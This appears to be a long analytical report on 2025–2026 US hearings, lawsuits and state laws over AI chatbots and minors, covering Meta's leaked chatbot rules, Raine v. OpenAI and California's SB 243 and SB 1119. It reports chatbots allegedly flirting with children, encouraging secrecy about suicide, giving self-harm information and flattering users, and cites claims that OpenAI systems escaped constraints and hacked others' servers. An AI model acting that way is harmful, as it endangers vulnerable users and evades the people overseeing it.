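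Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, who helped lead the group, explained why the leak mattered. "It's one thing for an algorithm to go astray," he said in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), adding that engineers can fix that. He thought it much worse for a company's leaders to adopt guidelines that authorize grooming.

Meta changed its chatbots' training again in late August. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, the new rules stopped the chatbots from discussing self-harm, eating disorders or sexual subjects with teenagers.

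In September the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they protect children from their chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they develop and approve characters, and how they make money from users' engagement. The last question bears on whether companies profit from harming children, about which the leaked rules offered little evidence. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law, because the commission issued them under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

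### The hearing

On 16 September, Hawley's subcommittee held what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Three Republican and four Democratic senators attended. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), shows almost no disagreement among them.

Three parents testified first. One was a Texas mother speaking publicly for the first time, under the name Jane Doe. She had sued Character.AI, alleging that it harmed her teenage son, who has autism. She said he became paranoid and began harming himself within months of downloading the app, and was now in residential treatment. She also said the company had forced the case into private arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

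Megan Garcia described the death of her son Sewell. She told the senators she had still not been allowed to read his last messages, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and the family was suing OpenAI. Raine said he and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

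The parents spoke under oath, but nobody at the hearing challenged their accounts of what had caused the harm. Hawley said he had invited the companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. None of them came. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay on teenage safety that morning.

The companies drew insults by staying away from the hearing. Blackburn called Meta's leaders "chickens" and twice read out her office telephone number. But staying away may have been safer than testifying. R.J. Reynolds's chief executive testified in 1994, and the company's own documents later undercut what he had said.

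The senators argued against blaming parents, which was the companies' most likely defence. Hawley pointed out that Doe had set screen-time limits and used parental controls. Blumenthal said that blaming parents was like telling a driver whose brakes had failed that he should have driven more carefully. Tobacco lawyers had blamed parents too, for smoking in front of their children, but a parent is harder to blame for a chatbot she has never heard of.

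Two experts followed. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37% of parents knew that their children used AI. By contrast, 8% of Australian children told eSafety in 2026 that they had ever used a companion. Differences in age and country might explain some of the gap in reported use, but much of it probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion.

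Torney's tests were more useful. With researchers at Stanford Medicine, his group had used accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds to talk to chatbots about suicide and eating disorders. Only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help, even when the tester referred to suicide plainly. Torney ranked Meta and Character.AI among the worst performers and said parents could not turn Meta AI off. Tests like these show what a product can do when a child is in danger, but not how many real children have such conversations.

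Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, explained why teenagers might be especially vulnerable. During puberty the brain becomes unusually sensitive to social feedback before it has developed much self-control, and a chatbot offers almost endless approval. Teenagers also need practice handling minor conflicts, and they don't get it from a chatbot that agrees with everything. He was firm about these risks, but when a senator asked about long-term effects, he said researchers "desperately" needed to do more work because AI was so new.

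### The comparisons with tobacco

Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled fighting the tobacco companies over "their addiction of children" when he first came to Congress. He said a quarter of children in grade schools used tobacco then and fewer than 5% do now. The first figure is close to the smoking rate among high-school seniors around 1990, so he may have misspoken when he said "grade schools." He concluded that even the most powerful industry could be beaten if its opponents united.

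The only tobacco measure Durbin named was the ban on smoking in aircraft, which was driven much more by arguments against secondhand smoke than by concern about young smokers. But his remedy for chatbots, a federal right to sue AI companies for harm caused by their systems, did follow the tobacco precedent. "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," he told the parents. The 1998 tobacco settlement also came from lawsuits, after Congress had failed to pass a bill.

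Garcia's comparison was broader. She reminded the senators that Congress had acted against industries that put profit before safety, and gave tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys as examples. These precedents are quite different, because seat belts improved cars and carmakers remained respectable after the law required belts, while cigarettes have no equivalent improvement.

Most of the hearing treated AI as a product that needs safeguards, as a car does. Doe said that she was not against AI and wanted safeguards "just like a seatbelt". Blumenthal compared AI to a toaster and an automobile. The witnesses and senators were making what Deephouse and colleagues call a performance challenge, which asks a company to do its job properly. On companion chatbots for children, they came closer to a value challenge. Torney wanted no AI companions for minors, and Raine asked why children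 needed them.

Raine's concern also extended beyond children. He said parental controls were the bare minimum, because he would not want a chatbot to treat a 20-year-old as it had treated his son. He pointed out that ChatGPT already refused to discuss some politically sensitive subjects, and argued that OpenAI could make it refuse to discuss suicide too. A rule based on that argument would also change the product for adults, which youth tobacco rules mostly avoided.

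### The rulebook as evidence

"They know exactly what is going on," Hawley said of the companies in his opening statement. The leaked rules support part of that claim.

The Reynolds papers are evidence that the company wanted young customers, because its executives wrote that they needed young smokers and tracked their share of the teenage market. The parts of Meta's rules that Reuters reported don't express a wish to attract children or estimate what a flirtatious chatbot might earn. The rules defined which chatbot output was acceptable, and a company can accept something it doesn't want. A flour mill, for example, might allow a few insect fragments in each sack because removing them all would cost too much.

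Meta would struggle to use the miller's excuse of necessity, because it deleted the passages from its chatbot rules within two weeks of hearing from Reuters. Changing the chatbots themselves may have been harder. Torney said that Meta AI was still giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before the hearing.

The rules are better evidence of knowledge, because whoever writes a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child must expect children to talk to it. The limit at age 13 is also hard to reconcile with Stone's word "erroneous", since somebody had considered the children's ages and chosen a cutoff. Meta cannot call a romantic reply to a child a malfunction if its own manual listed the reply as acceptable, whereas Reynolds could say that Joe Camel was meant for adults and had appealed to teenagers by accident.

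The rules show that Meta foresaw these conversations, but they don't prove it knew the conversations would injure children. The evidence that smoking kills was overwhelming by the time Joe Camel reached America, whereas research on how romantic conversations with a chatbot affect a 14-year-old had barely begun in 2025. Most people don't need research to judge that a machine shouldn't flirt with an eight-year-old, and that moral judgement probably explains the quick reaction better than any evidence of injury does. Hawley said that two Meta whistleblowers had testified a week earlier that the company suppressed research on harm to children. If they were right, that research would be much closer to the tobacco record than the rulebook is.

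The rules also don't show Meta's motive. Garcia told the senators that sexual conversations keep teenagers engaged, and Meta's staff may have tolerated them for that reason. But a lawyer who considered legality but not decency could have written the same passages. Hawley's demand for every draft was a sensible attempt to find out. The *Mangini* case forced Reynolds to produce millions of pages, which let readers follow the company's thinking over many years, whereas Reuters had a single document.

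Hawley was wrong to apply Meta's rules to another company. He displayed them and asked Garcia and Doe whether the same thing had happened to their sons, who had used Character.AI. He acknowledged that it was a different company, "but it's the same policy." Garcia agreed. Their sons' chats may well have resembled what Meta permitted, but nobody at the hearing produced a Character.AI policy that authorized them. The evidence that Character.AI's managers approved such chats is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Meta's managers did.

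The leak could also make such evidence rarer, because a company that saw Meta embarrassed may write less down. In 1980 Reynolds told its staff to change the words they used for young smokers, which made its later papers harder to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Meta's rules grim, but he called such documents some of the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave and wished that AI companies would be more open about these decisions.

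### What came of the inquiries

Two days after the hearing, Hawley extended his inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. He gave them and Meta until 17 October to produce their records (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Meta handed over some materials, according to BABL AI. Hawley later introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. The attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies again in late 2025, this time with detailed demands, including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the State of Connecticut.

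States have since won large sums from Meta, but over social media rather than chatbots. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million in a case alleging that the company had failed to protect children from online predators, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. That August, 51 attorneys general settled a suit over features of Facebook and Instagram that they said drove compulsive use. The suit had been filed in 2023, almost two years before the leak. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) notes that people had compared this wave of lawsuits to the tobacco litigation of the 1990s.

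The evidence in that case also resembled the evidence against tobacco companies more closely than the chatbot rules did. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they had obtained through the lawsuit. The states argued that these showed the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors.

*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the judge approved the deal. Meta will pay a little over $17 billion over ten years if Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and contribute to the fund, and less than $13 billion if they do not. Its obligations end after ten years, whereas the cigarette companies' payments have no end date.

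The settlement's main terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and better age assurance. The list published in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not mention chatbots. Some of the terms may still affect them, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at night can't use the chatbot inside it, and better age checks should help Meta identify which chatbot users are children. But the announced limits apply only to Facebook and Instagram, and Meta AI is also on WhatsApp.

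Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. By then, eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

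## The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT and teenagers

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did so fourteen months after families began suing it. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI builds frontier models and did not sell its chatbot, ChatGPT, as a companion.

Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, the case is harder for both sides. The families can't show a jury an app full of romantic characters, so they have to explain how a homework helper became dangerous. OpenAI can't easily bar minors from open-ended chat, as Character.AI did, because students use the same text box to ask about chemistry and despair.

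### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, set out the case most fully that October in *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* (2025).

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and life seemed meaningless. The Raines allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and urged him to keep his intentions from his family. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

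OpenAI's moderation software scanned Adam Raine's messages as he sent them. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted his parents. These records are the Raines' best evidence that OpenAI knew he was at risk, but they are automated and don't by themselves show that any person at the company knew. The Raines do not appear to have found an employee who read Adam's chats. The software was also erratic, allegedly giving a self-harm score of 0% to the last image he uploaded, hours before his death.

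According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count would include any replies urging him to call a suicide helpline.

The Raines make seven claims. In four of them, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of its dangers, pleading each allegation as both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and what Adam suffered before he died.

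In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, is defective by both tests. They say that no parent expects a study aid to coach a child toward suicide, and that OpenAI had a safer design available, since ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books.

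A maker has a duty to warn of dangers that it knew of or could have known of. A failure-to-warn claim suits a general-purpose chatbot especially well because a parent who would worry about a companion app may see no reason to supervise a homework aid. A warning could have made a difference.

### What the amendment added

The legal claims are the same as in the original *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint*. The main addition is a history of the rules that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT's behaviour.

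| Date | What OpenAI's rules said about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm; never encourage or enable self-harm; never quit the conversation |

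The Raines say that OpenAI wanted to keep users talking and so deliberately removed a rule that would have protected Adam. The wording did change, but less than they claim. The 2022 rule barred content that promotes self-harm, not every conversation with someone who feels suicidal. A flat "I can't answer that" is also a poor reply to a frightened teenager. Crisis-line counsellors try to keep callers talking too, although they can send for help and ChatGPT could not.

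If the complaint quotes ChatGPT's replies accurately, ChatGPT broke the rule against encouraging self-harm. That supports the Raines' claim that the product was defective, but it is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The Raines infer OpenAI's motive from the order of events. They quote no internal document in which anyone at OpenAI says that refusals were driving users away, whereas R.J. Reynolds's executives wrote down why they wanted young customers.

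In the complaint, the lawyers quote an apparent admission by OpenAI that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. Adam had died on 11 April, so he never used that version, though the model may well have flattered him before the update.

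### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used it. It said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, and argued that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of the product. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited evading safeguards or using ChatGPT for self-harm.

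The argument about causation is serious, and the Raines quote a message that supports it, in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But they need to prove only that the product was a substantial factor in his death, which an earlier illness does not rule out. A company that knows some of its users are suicidal can also foresee harm to them.

The 100 referrals are hard to judge without reading the chats around them, because a referral that ends the discussion is much more useful than one that the next message undermines.

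The terms of use are the weakest part of the defence. A rule against discussing self-harm is the kind of rule that a suicidal teenager will break, and under product law, makers are expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way it was built to respond to. OpenAI is using a contract to argue personal responsibility, as tobacco companies used the warning on cigarette packets.

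### The suits that followed

Most of the later suits concern adults. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of 83-year-old Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (a separate Fortune report, 2025).

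More suits followed in 2026. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes one over a 19-year-old student's death from an accidental overdose. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her adult daughter, Alice. *Carrier v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2026) lists the same seven claims as the Raines' suit, so the legal theory does not require the victim to be a child. If an adult's family wins, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT for everyone. But OpenAI can argue to a jury more forcefully than in Adam's case that the victim chose to use the product, because the victim was an adult.

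Some plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting there. They allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known the Tumbler Ridge shooter's plans, because its own system had flagged her account.

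Courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Adams's son while her estate's case went ahead in state court, according to Daily Journal (2026). The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's account stay blocked and told OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the danger, but the alleged victim's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

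California's courts have gathered many of the families' suits into one coordinated proceeding. One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father told KQED about Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and *Raine* does not appear to have a trial date. California's judges do not have to follow the 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI.

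### Florida and the other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit brings ten consumer-protection counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Uthmeier had already widened an investigation of the company to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

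On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In support, he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers, as Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. "Stop selling it to kids," he said in a video quoted by Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

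The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they raise the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 17 November California had also sued OpenAI, over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

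### What OpenAI changed

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. OpenAI conceded in the post that ChatGPT's safety training could "degrade" in long conversations. The chatbot might point a user to a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules.

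OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as memory. If the software detects a possible crisis, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when the account is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, and adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age. In February the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as Matthew Raine had asked at the Senate hearing, though it gave low use as the reason.

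In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
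| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers measure how often people talk to ChatGPT about suicide, but not how often ChatGPT makes their condition worse, because many people are suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI also did not break the figures down by age. Altman's remark that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse either, though the Raines' lawyers treat it as an admission. He calculated that number by multiplying the world's weekly suicides by ChatGPT's share of the world's population, without using the company's records.

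OpenAI reported that its newest model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at the company, wanted evidence of such progress beyond the company's own claims and called for regularly published figures that outsiders could track over time.

The Raines' lawyers call the new measures cosmetic. They object that parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and that a Washington Post reporter bypassed them within minutes. They also say the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its crisis alerts. But an alert can reach only a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and a teenager who is hiding something has a strong reason not to link them.

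Age prediction partly addresses this objection because it requires no action from parents. But nine months after OpenAI began using it, the eight states still accused the company of failing to take appropriate steps to assess whether users were children.

OpenAI's timing also looks bad. Parental controls are not hard to build, but the company offered them only after a family sued. On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the suit, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions, and that it would later allow erotica for verified adults. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published the estimates in the table above.

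### The "rushed release" allegation

The Raines also blame Adam's death on how OpenAI developed GPT-4o. They allege that Altman learned Google would unveil a new model on 14 May 2024, moved OpenAI's launch up to 13 May and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. They say this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. Their lawyers told reporters they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the product out to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

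Some of the evidence comes from people who worked at OpenAI. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of a safety team days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners.

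If this account is right, competition between AI companies contributed to a child's death, and a parent's grievance also concerns how frontier models are made. But the team whose work was "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks and was not checking how GPT-4o talked to a lonely 16-year-old, so another month of its tests might not have changed what happened to Adam.

The complaint's better argument is about what OpenAI tested. The Raines infer from a document OpenAI published in August 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions. The model scored 100% on self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations of several turns. The later tests probably also used harder examples, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, single-question tests would have missed a failure that appears after hundreds of messages, however many weeks OpenAI had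 spent on them.

A jury could find GPT-4o defective without deciding any of this, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's conduct. The schedule matters to the negligence claim. For the rush to count as a cause of Adam's death, a court would have to find that:

1. a reasonable company would have tested long conversations about self-harm before the launch
2. OpenAI skipped or shortened those tests to meet its date
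3. the tests would have exposed the failure that Adam met
4. OpenAI would then have fixed it, and the fix would probably have made a difference to him

The third and fourth findings are the hardest to prove. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI had revised both the model and its rules in the meantime. The company can therefore argue that the week in May 2024 no longer mattered. But the Raines can also accuse OpenAI of leaving the product on sale after having almost a year to find the fault, which may be easier to prove.

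Altman's part in the decision matters most for punitive damages. California allows them against a company only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a senior manager must have committed or approved the conduct. Carelessness alone would not meet that standard, but a finding that Altman knew of the danger and overruled the safety staff could.

The states have less to prove, because a deception claim does not require them to trace one death to one week of testing. They can argue that OpenAI promised safety to parents and everyone else while testing too little, and that this promise covers both a teenager's chats and an agent that breaks into a server. Iowa has added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Even so, a judge can treat teenagers' safety separately from the safety of agents. The Florida court, for example, could bar minors from ChatGPT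 without restricting the models OpenAI develops.

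## Chatbot laws for minors in the states and Congress, 2025 and 2026

Legislators acted before any court had decided whether a chatbot caused a child's death. By August 2026, 15 states had chatbot laws, most of them passed since January, and the House of Representatives had passed a federal bill. The main arguments had already come up in California in 2025, when two competing bills reached the governor.

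### California's two bills

SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, lets minors use companion chatbots but regulates how companies run them. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say it isn't one. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also send break reminders every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

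The reminders are a modest protection. If the law had been in force and had covered ChatGPT, Adam Raine, who used it 3.7 hours a day, would have seen about one reminder on a typical day.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, according to Newsday.

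Technology trade groups at first opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how several of them came to accept SB 243 after winning concessions. Legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits, delayed some duties, and exempted video games and smart speakers. The groups complained that AB 1064's definition of a companion would cover classroom tools and that its "subjective" standards would invite lawsuits. One of those standards restricted chatbots that prioritized validating a user's beliefs over accuracy.

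Some companies still opposed SB 243 after it was weakened. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto both bills. Child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243, including Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which warned that the bill could now "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded".

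On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) and vetoed AB 1064. He said the restrictions in AB 1064 were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots, according to AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

The objection has some merit, because a developer can hardly show that a language model will never give a dangerous reply, even if it can show that such replies are rare. OpenAI's own tests that month still found some bad replies in difficult conversations about suicide, so failures were foreseeable. Read strictly, AB 1064 might have barred teenagers from ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Its supporters could answer that a company with no product safe enough for children should not sell to them. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended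 chat for minors anyway.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". In the disclosures Lima-Strong found, four industry groups reported spending about $500,000 on California lobbying in the first half of 2025, compared with roughly $94,000 for Common Sense. Those totals cover many bills besides these two and stop before the summer, when the lobbying probably peaked, so they neither confirm nor refute the multimillion-dollar claim.

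### From a ballot measure to a second California law

Early in 2026 Common Sense, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The alliance was odd because the Raines were suing OpenAI at the time. Other child-safety and civil-society groups criticized both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. Their concern about bypassing it was reasonable, because California's legislators generally can't amend a voter-approved law unless the law itself allows it. By April Common Sense and OpenAI had paused the campaign.

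Two matching bills, AB 2023 and Padilla's SB 1119, then built on the measure's framework. As it stood in April, AB 2023 went far beyond SB 243:

- Companies would assess the risks to children, reduce them and submit to annual independent audits.
- By default, a child could spend one hour on a single conversation and two hours a day in total, and only a parent could change this.
- If a linked account showed a substantial risk of harm, the company would notify the parent within 24 hours.
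- The chatbot could not claim to be human or conscious, discourage a child from taking breaks, or flatter a child so much that it undermined the child's judgement.
- Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffered actual harm could sue.

The default limit would have cut Adam Raine's average day on ChatGPT nearly in half, although his parents could have lifted it.

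The California Senate passed SB 1119 by 39–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The Assembly passed it on 31 August and returned it to the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Ten days later, Lecher reported that Newsom had signed a set of child-safety bills, including limits on chatbot sessions (*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Those limits very probably come from SB 1119, though legislators may have changed the details since April.

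California is therefore set to get audits and session limits a year after industry groups helped strip audits out of SB 243. The paediatricians had feared that the weaker law would be an empty gesture, but in California, at least, stronger rules followed.

### What the states passed

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, up from 98 in 34 states in an earlier edition. A much larger count, 464 bills since 2025, includes bills on AI in health care.

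Far fewer bills became law. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, listed 16 enacted laws in August. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah each passed one in 2025, and the other 11 came in 2026. California's September law brought the 2026 total to at least 12, or roughly one in ten of that year's bills. Arizona's governor vetoed another bill.

| Type of rule | What it does | Examples |
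|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes companies tell users that the chatbot is not human | 14 of the 16 laws |
| Repeated reminders for minors | Makes companies remind minors every hour | Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Washington |
| Crisis protocol | Makes companies plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm | New York, California, Oregon |
| Sexual content | Makes companies keep sexual content from minors | California, Washington, Oregon |
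| Health advice | Restricts chatbots that offer therapy or health advice, or requires a warning | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |
| Child endangerment | Makes companies liable if a chatbot knowingly encourages a child toward harm | New Hampshire |
| Ban for minors | Keeps minors away from a type of chatbot | Toy bills passed by New York's legislature and California's Senate |

Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human is the most popular rule and probably the least useful to the children in these cases. Sewell Setzer's family and the Raines do not mainly complain that their sons were fooled into thinking the chatbot was a person. Juliana Peralta's family complains that the app never directed her to help, which a crisis protocol addresses directly.

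Laws like Oregon's let minors use chatbots but regulate what the chatbots may say to them. Outright bans have done badly. The bills that came closest to passing would ban toys with a companion chatbot inside, which few adults would mind losing.

States also disagree about who should enforce the rules. Miller reports in *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines* (2026) that Republican-led states rely on their attorneys general, while Democratic-led states let consumers sue. There are exceptions, such as New Hampshire's law, which had a Republican sponsor but includes a private right of action, allowing injured people to sue (Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026).

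Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, told Colorado legislators about her daughter's death and opposed the state's chatbot bill. She and other parents thought it too weak, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. The original version asked companies to try to prevent sexually explicit content. Senator Kyle Mullica, citing Juliana, won an amendment requiring chatbots to end sexually explicit conversations, and the bill passed the Senate 24–11, the Miami Herald reported. The governor signed it on 29 May.

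### Who wrote the bills

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared very similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with the law Oregon had just passed. All six bills followed Oregon's structure but departed from it in the same three ways.

All of the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. This exemption could spare Google and Meta, which build chatbots into products people already use, while leaving stand-alone companion apps fully covered. The bills also limited private lawsuits, in the strictest cases by letting only the attorney general enforce the law. Their rules for children applied only when a company had a narrowly defined kind of knowledge about a user's age. In Hawaii, the company had to have "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's rules covered only minors who held an account.

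A 13-year-old might open a chatbot without signing in and ask for help with her eighth-grade homework. Under Arizona's wording, the company would not have to give her any of the special protections for children, because she has no account. In Hawaii, lawyers could dispute whether one mention of eighth grade gives the company reasonable certainty that she is a minor.

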